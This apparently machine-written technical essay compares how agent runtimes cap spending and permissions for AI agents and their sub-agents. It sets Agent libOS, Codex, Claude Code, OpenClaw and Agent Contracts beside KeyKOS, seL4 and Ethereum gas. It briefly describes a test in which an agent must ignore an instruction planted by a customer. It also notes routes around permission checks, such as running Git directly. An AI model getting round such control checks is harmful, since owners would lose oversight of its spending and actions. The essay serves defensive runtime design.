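Charging the maximum can waste a budget if crashes are frequent. Five lost calls would use up 80,000 tokens of the parent agent's budget, even if the provider never received them. entelix instead charges no tokens or money for failed calls, so that a network fault can't use up the budget. But the provider may have done the work and billed for it before the connection failed. An agent that kept retrying such a call could run up a bill while its recorded spending stayed at zero. A limit on requests would still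 stop it, because entelix counts each request before sending it. Charging the maximum is safer for enforcing a strict spending cap.

### Why settlement can't undo an action

A database can undo a group of its own changes if one of them fails, but it can't undo a refund, because the payment company's systems are outside the transaction. If Agent libOS completes a refund and then fails to record what the call used, reversing its own entries would make the records wrong. Agent libOS therefore records the outcome first and settles the budget afterwards. If settlement fails, the reservation stays in the database until recovery handles it.

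A budget cap can work as designed and still stop an agent too late. tianpan.co's *The Budget Cap That Fires After the Action Already Shipped* describes an agent that has booked a flight, sent the confirmation and closed the support ticket by the time its budget runs out. A typical runtime checks the budget only between model calls, so if one model reply contains three tool calls, all three run before the next check. Reserving money for the model call doesn't change this, so the runtime must decide whether to admit each tool call separately.

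### When a call costs more than its reservation

The zero in the overshoot table depends on the reservation being large enough. According to Khan, the runtime must not underestimate the input tokens, the provider must respect the limit on the answer's length, and prices must stay the same during the run. The provider must also report usage correctly, because the runtime uses that report to decide how much of the reservation to free.

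The limit on output length is less reliable for models that reason before they answer. Khan reports that providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that this limit does not cover, and that a model can produce 5 to 50 times as many hidden tokens as visible ones. Khan recommends limiting reasoning tokens through the provider's own settings first and using the runtime's reservation as a second safeguard.

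Usage reports can also be wrong or incomplete. If an agent cancels an answer while it is still arriving, the final message with the token count may never come. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of the real usage, and 666 of 1,000 sessions went over their cap, with a mean excess of 13.9%. When the provider reported a fifth, every session went over, by 138% on average. The runtime couldn't detect either fault because its own records showed spending still within the limit.

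In the simulation, comparing the records with the actual bill after every third call cut the second figure to about 23%. This is hard to do in practice because billing data can lag. AWS's, for example, can be up to a day old. An owner who distrusts the usage reports can instead treat every reservation as the final charge. The cap then holds even if the reports are wrong, but the agent loses the money that settlement would have returned.

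### What reservations hold back

A reservation blocks other work for as long as it lasts. In the $10 example, agent D had to wait even though the other three agents needed only $3.60 of the $9 they had reserved. This matters more when the largest possible cost far exceeds the usual one, as it can with language models.

Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, uses reservations to enforce quotas on tokens per minute and per day, not on money. AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* explains that the service first deducts the request's input tokens, plus the most output tokens the request allows, from the quota. It adjusts the amount as the model writes and returns the unused tokens at the end. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint* states that this endpoint, one of the service's access points, refuses a request with error code 429 if the reservation would exceed the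 quota.

If a developer doesn't set a maximum answer length, Bedrock reserves enough tokens for the longest answer the model can produce. An article on re:Post, AWS's community site, gives the example of a request to Claude Sonnet with 1,000 input tokens. Bedrock reserves 65,000 tokens for it, but the answer uses only 100. According to the article, such reservations are the most common cause of unexpected refusals. With a quota of a million tokens per minute, 15 of these requests at once would leave no room for another. Limiting answers to 1,000 tokens would make room for 500 requests, but could cut off the occasional long answer.

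A better estimate of the input also helps. Khan's simplest method, which works from the length of the text in bytes and adds a safety margin, reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5 times. A method that adjusts to earlier calls lowered the median to 2.1. Asking the provider to count the tokens first brought the reservation close to the actual cost, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. That delay is small for an agent that works overnight, but a customer waiting for a chatbot would notice it.

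In a live test with a five-cent cap, Khan's runtime completed 22 of 40 tasks for 4.04 cents and refused the other 18. The remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for about five more tasks at the average cost, but it was too little to reserve the maximum cost of even one.

Queueing requests instead of refusing them lets a runtime use some of the budget that would otherwise go unused. In Khan's test with three sub-agents, the runtime refused two. If it had queued them, the first call would have settled at 23 units and left 37 free, enough for a second reservation of 31. The third sub-agent still would not have fit within the budget.

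Crashes can also leave behind reservations for money that nobody is using. The guidance for runcycles, a protocol for reserving agent budgets, calls these "zombie reservations" and recommends that reservations expire quickly, typically after 10 to 30 seconds. A model call can easily take longer. If its reservation expires while it is still running, another agent can reserve the same money, and total spending can again exceed the cap. For long operations, the protocol has agents reserve and settle money in small pieces. This keeps the cap strict only if the operation can stop when it fails to get the next piece, and a refund or a deployment usually can't stop halfway.

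For a single agent making cheap calls, checking the budget after each call is often good enough. The accounting agent's calls were about $3.30 each, so checking its $100 limit after every call would have kept any overspend to about $3.30. Reservations are worth using when calls that can run at once could together use a large share of the remaining budget, as with four $3 calls and $10 left.

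## Dividing a budget among sub-agents

Reservations keep a group of agents within a budget, but they don't determine which agent should get the money. In the $10 example, agent D had to wait only because it asked last. When the checkout agent starts several sub-agents, it can let them all spend from one pool or give each its own share. The choice matters most when one sub-agent uses far more than expected.

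### One pool or separate shares

Docker Agent's sub-agents share a single session budget. Docker explains that if each sub-agent got its own copy, starting more of them would multiply the run's limit. With ten sub-agents, a $0.50 limit would become $5.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar pool. rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] add rollout token budget configuration (1/N)*, the code change that introduced the setting, describes a token budget that all the agents in one run share. OpenAI's *示例配置*, a sample configuration file from September 2026, lists the feature as under development and off by default.

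Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation*, explains that Codex tells each agent how many tokens are left in the shared pool as it falls past set levels. When the pool is empty, each agent may finish its current answer before stopping. Ten agents writing 2,000-token answers could therefore overshoot the budget by 20,000 tokens.

The number of tokens such a pool covers also depends on how they are weighted. Codex can give input tokens a lower weight than output tokens. The default weight is 1.0 for both, but rka-oai's example sets the input weight to 0.1. At that weight, a pool of 100,000 would cover a million input tokens.

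A shared pool leaves no budget idle, but one sub-agent can use up what the others need. HM's *Building Kill-Switches for Autonomous AI Agents* gives the example of a parent and four sub-agents that together need 260,000 tokens to build one feature. The research sub-agent should need 40,000, but if it keeps rereading the same 50 files, it uses up the session's tokens before the others finish.

HM addresses this by capping each sub-agent separately, with 50,000 tokens for research and more for the two that write most of the code. This stops the rereading early. However, each sub-agent counts only its own tokens, and nothing ties the caps to a total. If the sub-agents start helpers with their own caps, the run's total keeps growing.

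A parent can avoid both problems by subtracting each sub-agent's share from its own budget. But this can leave unused tokens with one sub-agent when another needs them. For example, one sub-agent may finish with 15,000 tokens to spare after another has stopped for lack of 2,000.

Agent libOS takes a middle course. It caps each sub-agent's spending and also charges that spending to the parent's budget, so the caps can add up to more than the parent has. Together the sub-agents still can't exceed the parent's budget, and less of it goes unused, but a sub-agent that starts late may have little left to spend.

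| Design | Does the total hold? | What can a greedy sub-agent take? | Who can use what it leaves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pool | Yes | Everything | The others, at once |
| Separate caps, no total | No | Its cap | Nobody, since there is no common budget |
| Separate caps within a total | Yes | Its cap | The others, at once, up to their caps |
| Separate shares | Yes | Its share | The parent, once the sub-agent finishes |

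The "yes" entries assume that the runtime reserves money before each call.

Separate budgets protect the other sub-agents only if the runtime stops just the one that ran out. Docker Agent lets a developer give agents different budgets, but it stops the whole run when any one budget runs out. If a researcher sub-agent used up its budget, the test writer would be stopped too, even if it had budget left.

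### The conservation rule

When a parent divides its budget, the sub-agents' allowances plus what the parent keeps must never exceed what the parent had:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ + kept ≤ B

B is the parent's unspent budget at the time of the split, and each b is one sub-agent's allowance. The allowances can't add up to more than B, a rule Ye and Tan (2026) call a conservation law in *Agent Contracts*. It applies to each resource separately, so a parent can't make up for handing out too much money by handing out fewer tokens.

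Concordat, a Python library for controlling what agents may do and when, enforces the rule by subtracting a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's budget when the parent hands over work. This prevents the two from spending the same tokens. A sub-agent must also have a limit on every resource that its parent has a limit on (Sikaroudi, 2026). Otherwise, a parent with $2 left could start a sub-agent with a token limit but no money limit, which could then spend any amount on paid tools. The library also has to reject negative allowances, which an early version accepted.

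Suppose the checkout agent has 100,000 tokens left and requests three sub-agents. One will trace when the fault entered the code, one will write the tests, and one will read the payment company's documentation. The agent estimates that the jobs will need tokens in the ratio 3:2:1. It holds back 10,000 and splits the other 90,000 into 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000.

The table shows what each agent has left to spend as the work goes on. The reader agent hasn't spent anything yet, which keeps the numbers simple.

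| Step | Parent | Tracer | Test writer | Test writer's helper | Reader | Spent so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parent splits its budget | 10,000 | 45,000 | 30,000 | – | 15,000 | 0 |
| The tracer finishes, having used 30,000 | 25,000 | – | 30,000 | – | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| The test writer starts a helper with 12,000 | 25,000 | – | 18,000 | 12,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| The test writer uses 8,000 and the helper 4,000 | 25,000 | – | 10,000 | 8,000 | 15,000 | 42,000 |
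| The parent cancels the test writer and the helper | 43,000 | – | – | – | 15,000 | 42,000 |

Every row adds up to 100,000. The tracer returns its unused 15,000 to the parent's pool. The helper, a grandchild of the checkout agent, doesn't change the parent's figures because its tokens come out of the test writer's share. Each added layer of sub-agents can only divide what the layer above already had.

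Cancelling a helper takes more care than letting it finish, because the runtime has to stop the helper before returning its 8,000 tokens to the parent. Otherwise the parent could give those tokens to another sub-agent while the helper was still spending them. For the same reason, a model call already under way has to keep its reservation until it settles.

When OpenClaw cancels a sub-agent, it also cancels all of that sub-agent's descendants. A user can also reset a whole conversation, which should stop all of its unfinished sub-agents. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, if some of them fail to stop, the program reports the failure and leaves the conversation in place so that the user can try again. A runtime that returns unused budgets could likewise release the tokens only after every descendant has stopped.

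### Setting the shares

Ye and Tan's framework gives each agent a contract that specifies its task, tools, budget, time limit and conditions for success. A parent can issue contracts to its sub-agents, and Ye and Tan describe three ways to set their budgets.

If the parent can estimate how hard each job is, it divides the money in proportion:

bⱼ = (wⱼ ÷ sum of all w) × (B − reserve)

Here wⱼ is the estimated difficulty of job j. The checkout agent used this method with weights of 3, 2 and 1. If the parent cannot tell which jobs are harder, it can divide the budget equally. It can also ask each sub-agent how much it needs and let a coordinator decide, with a cap on each request because a sub-agent may ask for too much.

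In all three cases, Ye and Tan hold back a reserve, typically 10–15% of the budget, for coordination and unexpected costs. As sub-agents finish, their unused tokens join it:

pool = reserve + sum of (allowance − use) for every finished sub-agent

After the tracer finishes, the pool is 10,000 + (45,000 − 30,000) = 25,000, as in the table.

The formula counts only finished sub-agents, so returning unused tokens helps most when the jobs run one after another. If the tracer and the reader start together and the reader runs out first, the tracer's spare 15,000 tokens are not yet back in the pool. The parent could start with smaller shares and keep more in the pool, but then more sub-agents would have to stop partway through and request tokens.

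### What the Agent Contracts tests measured

Ye and Tan tested their contracts on 70 programming problems. A coder agent wrote a solution, and a reviewer agent ran it against test cases, then approved it or sent it back for another round. The agents tried each problem once with a contract and once without.

| | With a contract | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | 50,000 | None |
| Maximum rounds | 3 | 6 |
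| Agents told about their budget | Yes | No |
| Average tokens used | 3,461 | 34,606 |
| Average model calls | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Problems solved | 52.9% | 60.0% |

The contracts cut token use by 90%, and the agents solved 37 problems instead of 42. Ye and Tan treat this difference as not significant (p = 0.13), but with only 70 problems, the test can't rule out a real loss of that size.

The token limit itself can't have stopped any of these runs. Even without a contract, the average run used fewer than 50,000 tokens. No run with a contract can have reached 50,000, because a single one would have raised the variance above 30 million, and it was 10.1 million.

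The saving must therefore have come from the other differences between the groups. Agents under the contract had half the maximum number of rounds, prompts showing how much they had used, and a limit of six model calls. Average tokens per call fell from about 3,800 to about 770, so fewer calls can't explain the whole saving. The prompts may have led the agents to write shorter answers. The lower round limit may also have cut off later calls, which use the most tokens because the conversation has grown by then. To separate these two effects, Ye and Tan would have needed a group with the lower round limit but no budget prompts.

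An owner may care more about the worst runs than about the average. Without a contract, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, twice the average, which suggests that a few runs used far more than the rest. With a contract, it was about 3,200. A limit of 50,000 tokens would have stopped some of those runs even if it had no effect on the others.

The second test comes closer to dividing a budget. A researcher, an analyser and a report writer worked in turn on each of 50 research topics. Their allowances could total at most 100,000 tokens, and the researcher could make at most six web searches. Ye and Tan report zero violations of the conservation rule. Yet in one run, an agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the runtime halted it.

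Both statements are true because the zero refers to allowances. Before the agents started, the program that issued the contracts made sure that their allowances added up to no more than 100,000 tokens. An allowance of 40,000 passes that check even if the agent later exceeds it. If the other two agents had received and used the remaining 60,000, the run would have totaled 116,000 tokens with no violation on record.

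Ye and Tan acknowledge that their runtime can prevent the next call but can't prevent a single call from using a very large number of tokens. If the runtime checked after every call, the last call must have used more than 16,000 tokens.

An overrun like this counts as a negative return in the pool formula (40,000 − 56,000 = −16,000). Even a 15% reserve would not cover it, so the parent would have to give a later agent less or exceed its own limit. Reserving the maximum usage before each call would have prevented the overrun. Concordat reduces the risk by limiting the length of each answer to the tokens that remain, but a long input can still push an agent over its budget.

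The contracts also made the quality of the research reports more consistent, as scored by several language models. The variance of the scores was 26.7 times lower with contracts, but most of that difference arose because one run without a contract failed completely. Excluding that run, the variance was 1.4 times lower.

### Limits on depth and number

A runtime can limit the number of sub-agents as well as what they spend. Each one uses memory and processor time on the owner's computer, and its report takes up space in the parent's conversation.

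A depth limit restricts how many layers of sub-agents can exist below the main agent, and a concurrency limit restricts how many can run at once. A runtime can also cap the total number over a session. Depth matters because numbers multiply from one layer to the next. If every agent starts f sub-agents and there are d layers, the total is

f + f² + … + fᵈ

The best-known coding agents set very different defaults:

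| Program and date of documentation | Layers below the main agent | Sub-agents at once | Total in a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, November 2026 | 3 | 20 per session | No limit |
| Codex, June 2026 | 1 | 6 per session | None stated |
| OpenClaw, October 2026 | 5 | 5 per agent | None stated |

OpenClaw's limit of five active sub-agents applies to each agent separately, so it is less strict than the limit of 20 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The main agent can have five active sub-agents, each of those can have five more, and so on for five layers. These defaults allow 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 sub-agents at once. Lowering the depth limit to two would reduce that to 30. A second setting allows each agent eight sub-agents running at the same time, but it has no effect with the default limit of five.

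Claude Code allows up to 20 sub-agents to run at once across a whole session. An attempt to start another fails with an error message that includes an instruction not to retry. According to Anthropic's documentation, a finished sub-agent counts toward the limit when it resumes but can resume even if 20 others are running, and the limit doesn't apply in sessions that use a mode called ultracode. The total number of sub-agents has no limit, so a session could also run hundreds of them one after another. In the third layer, the runtime normally withholds the tool for starting sub-agents, so a sub-agent there has to do the work itself.

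Codex had the lowest default depth limit. OpenAI's *Subagents* warns that with more layers, a broad instruction to delegate can lead to "repeated fan-out", in which sub-agents start further sub-agents and use more tokens. The figures may have changed since. The sample configuration from September renames the concurrency setting, gives six only as an example and lets Codex choose the default. It lists no depth setting.

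OpenAI also has a test version of a multi-agent service for developers who build their own agents. It allows three sub-agents at once by default, counted across all layers, and sets no fixed limit on the number of layers.

Codex also limits delegation through the prompt. Vaughan describes a default mode in which the model is instructed not to start sub-agents unless the user asks for them. Another mode encourages the model to delegate whenever parallel work would help. Vaughan blames that mode for a case in which a user's log showed 632 session loops running within one second. The user's weekly token allowance ran out 20 to 50 times faster than with one agent.

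Limiting the number of agents can't replace a budget. Ye and Tan describe a company that ran four research agents, which none of the default limits in the table would have prevented. Two of the agents kept asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000.

A budget can limit the number of agents. If the runtime follows the conservation rule and gives every sub-agent at least 5,000 tokens that it can't pass on to others, a budget of 100,000 tokens can support at most 20 sub-agents at once. This is true whether the parent starts all 20 itself or they form a chain 20 layers deep.

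### Making a sub-agent keep some of the work

A depth limit can block useful delegation. For example, a limit of one layer prevents a sub-agent that reviews code from starting another to verify each fault it finds. In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) try to block only pointless delegation, in which each agent hands its entire task to another and none of them does any work.

Lossless Context Management (LCM) is a system that lets an agent work with more text than its model can process at once. Ehrlich and Blackman built it into a coding agent called Volt. Before a sub-agent in Volt can start another, it has to describe both the work it is handing over and the work it will keep. If it can't say what it will keep, the runtime refuses the request and tells it to do the job itself. The test writer could hand over the tests for refunds and keep the tests for double charges, but it could not hand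 over the whole job of writing the tests.

The rule doesn't apply to the main agent, because it has no parent whose task it could pass on. Sub-agents that only explore and read files are exempt because they can't start other sub-agents. A sub-agent that splits its job into two or more independent parts and runs them in parallel doesn't have to keep anything either.

Ehrlich and Blackman argue that a depth limit is unnecessary because each sub-agent in a chain passes on less work than it received, so the chain has to end. That would follow if the runtime could measure work as it measures tokens, but it has only the model's descriptions of the work and can't calculate the difference between them. A sub-agent could keep "check the result" and hand over everything else, and the next one could do the same.

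The exception for parallel work leaves a larger gap. If every sub-agent splits its job between two more, the tenth layer has 1,024 agents, and the runtime never requires any of them to state what work it is keeping. Ehrlich and Blackman saw no runaway delegation in their evaluation, but they were testing how well Volt answers questions about long texts and did not try to provoke the fault.

The rule can still catch waste that a budget would allow. Suppose each sub-agent uses 5,000 tokens to read its task and brief the next one. If five sub-agents in a row pass on the same 30,000-token job, only 5,000 tokens remain for the work, even though the conservation rule holds at every step. A runtime could combine the rule with a budget by requiring a sub-agent to keep enough tokens for the work it says it will do. It would still need a depth limit, because a sub-agent could describe its share convincingly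 and then delegate that too.

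## How budgets relate to permissions

A permission determines what an agent may do, while a quota, such as a budget, determines how much of something it may use. Using a quota reduces what is left, but using a permission doesn't. Likewise, a parent agent that gives a sub-agent 45,000 tokens has 45,000 fewer for itself, but it can still read the repository after giving the sub-agent permission to read it.

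A runtime can let agents copy permissions, but it has to prevent them from copying budgets. A second copy of a read permission doesn't let an agent do anything new, while a second copy of a 10,000-token budget lets it use 20,000 tokens.

### Why narrowing doesn't limit totals

Suppose the shop's owner allows the checkout agent to send up to ten emails to customers who paid twice. The agent starts five sub-agents and gives each the same permission. This satisfies the rule of attenuation, because no sub-agent has a wider permission than its parent. Yet the six agents can now send 60 emails in total. If each sub-agent starts five more on the same terms, 31 agents can send 310 emails.

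Attenuation compares each sub-agent's permissions with its parent's separately, so it doesn't limit the total across agents. As with tokens, the runtime can limit the total by dividing the ten emails among the six agents or by making them share one counter. With a shared counter, each agent's permission to send emails doesn't specify a number, and the runtime refuses the eleventh email, whichever agent tries to send it.

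Agent libOS combines budgets and permissions by having some permissions expire after a set number of uses. A user can save an agent's state and later start a new agent from it. If the saved agent had one deployment left, two copies could each deploy once. To prevent this, Agent libOS leaves out limited-use permissions when it starts a copy. It also reserves the copy's budget from the current parent's budget.

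### Six conditions for one operation

Zhang's full admission rule for Agent libOS has six conditions, and all of them must hold:

live process AND capability AND task ceiling AND policy or human approval AND budget AND concrete operation

The table shows how the rule applies to two versions of the checkout agent that both ask to deploy the repaired shop. One has plenty of budget but no permission to deploy, and the other has permission but has used up its budget.

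| Condition | What the runtime checks | Budget, no right | Right, no budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live process | The agent is still running | Yes | Yes |
| Capability | It holds the right to deploy this shop | **No** | Yes |
| Task ceiling | The current task allows deployments | Yes | Yes |
| Policy or approval | A fixed rule or a person allows this one | Yes | Yes |
| Budget | Enough remains to cover it | Yes | **No** |
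| Concrete operation | The request goes through the runtime's own deployment function | Yes | Yes |
| Decision | | Refuse | Refuse |

More budget would not help the first agent because, as Zhang puts it, "a budget does not authorize the operation it measures". The second agent needs only more budget. But if the owner increases its budget so that it can finish its tests, it can also deploy. Running out of budget had prevented the deployment only by accident. An owner should therefore check what an agent is allowed to do before increasing its budget.

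A task ceiling can restrict a capability that the agent received before the task began. For example, an agent may have the right to change anything in the repository from earlier work, but the owner can set a ceiling for the current task that limits changes to the payment code. The ceiling can also cap the agent's budgets, and sub-agents can receive the same ceiling or a lower one. A high ceiling doesn't grant any permissions, since the agent still needs the capability.

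The ceiling depends on the owner writing it correctly. If the owner leaves out the field for outside effects, the ceiling doesn't restrict them. An empty list forbids them all, though in an older version of the format it meant no restriction. If the owner doesn't write a ceiling, the record limits what the agent can request but not what the owner can grant later.

Approval is just as specific. When a rule requires a person's decision, the runtime shows that person the exact operation, and a one-time approval creates a permission that can be used once. The runtime checks the request again before running it. If the owner approves version 12 of the shop but the agent has since changed its request to version 13, the approval no longer applies.

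The last condition prevents an agent from getting the same result another way. Zhang's example is Git, the program that records changes to source code. An agent that can write any Git command can use Git's many options to start other programs or send code elsewhere. Agent libOS instead offers a fixed set of Git operations and checks each one separately. This works only if the agent has no other way to run Git, because an agent with permission to run arbitrary programs could run Git directly, with all the rights of the user account.

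### What the tests of Agent libOS covered

Zhang tested the runtime on 33 scripted tasks, and all 33 passed. Zhang also reports that none of 119 effects was unauthorised and that the runtime wrongly refused none of 119 allowed actions. Both figures describe the same 119 actions. Neither includes the forbidden attempts that the runtime blocked, because the first counts only actions that took place and the second counts only actions that the rules allowed.

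Zhang also ran the same tasks with three simpler setups. One called the tools directly, one asked for confirmation first, and one allowed or blocked whole categories of tools. Each let 20 forbidden effects through, and the category filter also refused 15 of 24 allowed actions. These setups deliberately lacked most of Agent libOS's checks, so the results don't show how well commercial products would do.

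Zhang also removed protections from the full runtime one at a time. When copied agents no longer received narrower permissions, one forbidden effect got through. When agents could reach each other's private data, two did. None of these variants removed the budget check, and budgets aren't on Zhang's list of the boundaries that the tasks cover. The evidence is therefore much better for the permission conditions than for the budget condition.

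A real model controlled the agent in 42 further runs. Twelve covered four kinds of work, such as repairing code and handling a customer's order, and all twelve were safe and successful. In the order task, the agent had to ignore an instruction planted by a customer and issue exactly one partial refund. A system that failed one time in ten would still pass all twelve runs about 28% of the time.

The other 30 runs compared agents that initially saw a short list of tools with agents that saw the full list. Both groups had the same permissions, and the comparison was not about safety. All 30 runs reached the required result, though four failed to meet some other criterion, such as ending properly. The short list reduced the text sent to the model by about a third but required almost twice as many calls.

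Zhang designed both the runtime and the tasks, and used one model for the live runs. The 33 scripted tasks follow fixed plans, so their agents, unlike an attacker, never look for a way around a refusal. The results show that the checks work in the cases Zhang thought of, but they do not give a failure rate for other people's agents.

### Time and storage as capabilities in KeyKOS

Agent libOS keeps permissions and amounts in separate records. Some older operating systems instead made the resource itself a capability that a program holds.

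*The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, by Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues, describes a system that Tymshare began developing in 1975 and put into production in 1983. Tymshare, where the compiler had overwritten the billing file, had customers who didn't trust one another. It wanted strong security and more accurate accounting than any system then offered.

KeyKOS calls its capabilities keys. Every running program has a key to a meter, which contains an amount of processor time. *Security in KeyKOS* (Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues) explains that a meter key lets its holder use the time but not change the amount. Programs can copy their keys, but a copied meter key leads to the same meter, so two programs with keys to a three-second meter share those three seconds. KeyKOS can let programs copy keys freely without letting them use the same time twice, because the meter holds the amount.

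A program that manages a meter can pass on part of its time by creating a submeter. The time a program uses is deducted from its own meter and every meter above it. In a mailing-list post, *Questions about KeyKOS*, Schnabel (2019) asked whether a program could give a child more time than it had itself. Mark Miller replied that it could, at least nominally. A ten-second meter might have two submeters of eight seconds each. If the first program uses all eight of its seconds, the second can use only two before the parent meter reaches zero, even though its own meter still has six left. Agent libOS's budgets for sub-agents work the same way.

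When a meter reaches zero, the program stops but loses none of its data. KeyKOS then calls the meter's keeper, a separate program that decides what happens next. Bill Frantz, one of the system's developers, explained in the same discussion that each meter has its own keeper, which receives the authority to refill that meter when it runs out. Refilling a submeter doesn't let the program continue if the parent meter is empty, because running time is deducted from both.

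Storage comes from space banks. In an example from Bomberger and colleagues, a department buys a megabyte and receives a key to a bank with 256 four-kilobyte pages. An official bank gives out each page only once and returns an error when it has none left. A program can also hold a bank just to make smaller banks for others. Destroying one of those banks frees all the storage that came from it.

Meters had serious faults. Shah (2026), in *Questions regarding KeyKOS, EROS, CapROS*, asked whether later systems had kept them. Jonathan Shapiro, who worked on EROS, a successor to KeyKOS, replied that meters needed replacing and that Hardy had reluctantly agreed. A meter limited how much time a program could use but couldn't guarantee when it would run, which is a problem for anything with a deadline. The tree of meters also had no maximum depth, so a clever user could interfere with the scheduler.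 An agent's token budget has the same timing problem, since having 50,000 tokens doesn't guarantee that the provider will answer in time.

### Memory and processor time in seL4

seL4, a later member of the same family, treats memory and processor time differently. According to Grosvenor and Walker (2026), in *seL4 Reference Manual*, the kernel (the core of the operating system) keeps the memory it needs at start-up and gives the first program capabilities to all the rest. That program can split a region into smaller ones and pass them on.

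Suppose a program has a region of 1,024 kilobytes and gives one child 512 and another 256. The kernel marks how much of the region it has allocated, here 768 kilobytes, and never moves the mark past the end, so the children's shares can't exceed the whole. The kernel also refuses to copy a capability to unallocated memory once the holder has made anything from that memory, because another program might use the copy to allocate the same space again.

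The kernel records which capability each one came from, so a parent can revoke its children's capabilities in one operation, even if the children have passed copies to other programs. Revoking them destroys whatever the children had built in that memory. The marker goes back to the start only when nothing from the region remains, so if the first child finishes while the second is still using its share, the parent can reuse the first child's 512 kilobytes as a block but can't merge them back into the full region.

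*Scheduling-Context Capabilities* (Lyons, McLeod and colleagues, 2018) introduced an object called a scheduling context, which limits processor time with a budget and a period, such as five milliseconds in every ten. A program that uses its five milliseconds waits until the next period to get five more. This limits the rate of use, like an owner's daily cap, whereas a KeyKOS meter holds a total that, once used up, stays at zero until someone refills it.

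The kernel doesn't check whether the budgets for a processor total more than 100% of its time. Two programs could each have a scheduling context for 60% of the same processor, and they would not both get it. A scheduling context only caps each program's share, so the system's designer has to make sure that the total is within the limit.

A program also can't pass on part of its time. It can create a new scheduling context from memory, but the context starts empty, and only the holder of a separate control capability can give it time. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's designers, told Shah that the team had considered letting holders split their budgets but hadn't seen a convincing need. Heiser added that one stretch of time can't simply replace another, and that switching between programs takes time. Dividing tokens among sub-agents has a similar overhead, since each additional sub-agent uses some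 to read its instructions.

A program can still lend all its remaining time by calling a service that has no scheduling context, which then runs on the caller's time until it replies. In KeyKOS, by contrast, a called program used its own meter. The difference would matter to a testing service that several agents share. One agent with huge requests can use up the service's budget and leave the others without tests, unless each request runs on the budget of the agent that sent it.

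Lending time requires some trust, because a faulty service might never reply and so never return the time. The service also takes a risk, because the caller's time may run out partway through the request. seL4 lets a service name a timeout handler, which can send the caller an error and prepare the service for its next request.

### Gas in Ethereum

Ethereum, a blockchain that runs small programs called contracts, charges for each step of computation in a unit called gas. When one contract calls another, it passes on some of its gas, so the called contract works with a delegated quota. Buterin (2016), in *EIP-150*, set the largest amount that a caller can pass on:

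G − ⌊G ÷ 64⌋

G is the gas the caller has left after paying for the call itself, and the brackets mean rounding down. A caller with 6,400,000 units can pass on at most 6,300,000, leaving at least 100,000 to finish its own work. The rule forces every caller to hold a reserve of about 1.6%, far below the 10–15% that Ye and Tan recommend for agents.

The rule also limits how deeply calls can nest. Ethereum previously allowed 1,024 nested calls. Under the new rule, each level has at least a 64th less gas than the one above, so at most about half is left after 44 levels, even before any is spent on work. Buterin estimated that calls could in practice nest about 340 deep. The gas budget therefore became the effective depth limit, which removed a type of attack in which someone deliberately brought a contract close to the fixed limit.

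Ethereum calls that asked for more gas than the caller had left used to fail with an error. Ethereum now reduces the request to the maximum allowed and makes the call. According to a later Ethereum proposal, the drawback is that the called contract may get less gas than the caller specified and fail, while the caller has enough left to finish successfully. This is a problem for contracts that carry out transactions for other people, because they need to know whether the call would have failed even with enough gas.

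A runtime that grants an agent less than it requested can cause the same confusion. If the checkout agent asks for 200,000 tokens for its test writer and gets 80,000, the test writer may stop early. The checkout agent might then report that nobody can reproduce the double charge. The runtime can prevent this by attaching the reduced amount to the test writer's result, so the checkout agent can tell a failed attempt from an unfinished one.

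A caller can keep a reserve of some resources and pass on others in full. The Ethereum Foundation's *test call forwarded gas 63 64* covers newer rules under which storing data draws on a separate fund. The caller passes on all of this fund and keeps back a 64th only of its ordinary gas, which it needs to finish its own computation.

### What each arrangement makes easy

All of these systems let a holder pass on part of what it has, except seL4 in the case of processor time. They differ in how they prevent double spending and in what the holder can get back.

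| Resource | What prevents double spending | How a holder passes on part | What it can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent libOS budgets | The runtime charges every agent above the one that spends | A cap for the sub-agent | The unspent part |
| KeyKOS meters | Copied keys lead to one meter | A submeter | The unused time |
| KeyKOS space banks | The bank gives out each page once | A smaller bank | All the storage |
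| seL4 memory | The kernel marks what it has allocated | A smaller region | All the memory |
| seL4 processor time | Only the control capability can fill a context | It can't, but it can lend the whole | The time left, when the service replies |
| Ethereum gas | The amount passed on comes off the caller's | An amount attached to the call | What the called contract leaves |

The last column depends more on the resource than on the design. Memory is reusable, so a parent can get all of it back, but processor time and tokens can't be recovered once a program has used them. A sub-agent's place under a concurrency limit is also reusable, because it becomes free when the sub-agent stops. An owner who revokes a sub-agent's quota early therefore gets back its place and any unused tokens.

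Keeping separate records for permissions and budgets makes revocation more precise. In Agent libOS, an owner can take away an agent's right to deploy but leave its tokens, so that it can still write a report on the fault. In KeyKOS, taking away a program's meter stops all its work at once, which is useful in an emergency but too broad for most other purposes.

Capabilities make it easier to bill the right party, because a request can carry the quota it draws on. They are less useful for finding out afterwards who did what. If two programs use copies of one meter key, the meter shows only their combined use, so a manager who wants separate figures has to give each program its own submeter. For each operation, Agent libOS records the agent, the permission, any approval and the cost together. An auditor can use those records to trace a deployment to the person who approved it, but an agent can't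 use an old approval in the log as permission for a new deployment.

A single capability can set both what a program may do with a resource and how much it may use only when using the resource does little harm by itself. A key to a space bank is enough for storage, since filling 256 pages affects nobody outside the bank. A token budget is similar. But an agent with $50 could buy a test server or pay a stranger, so it needs both a spending limit and a separate permission that names whom it may pay.

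## Narrowing permissions when work is delegated

When an agent delegates a job, the owner's permission may pass through several programs. In the shop, the owner authorises the checkout agent, which starts the test writer, which calls a tool that runs tests. At each handoff, the runtime keeps only the intersection of the two sets of permissions, meaning those that the sender has and the receiver's role also allows.

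| Who | What its role allows | What it ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | – | Read, write, run and deploy, on the repository, order records, test server and live shop |
| Checkout agent | Read, write and run, on the repository, order records and test server | Everything its role allows |
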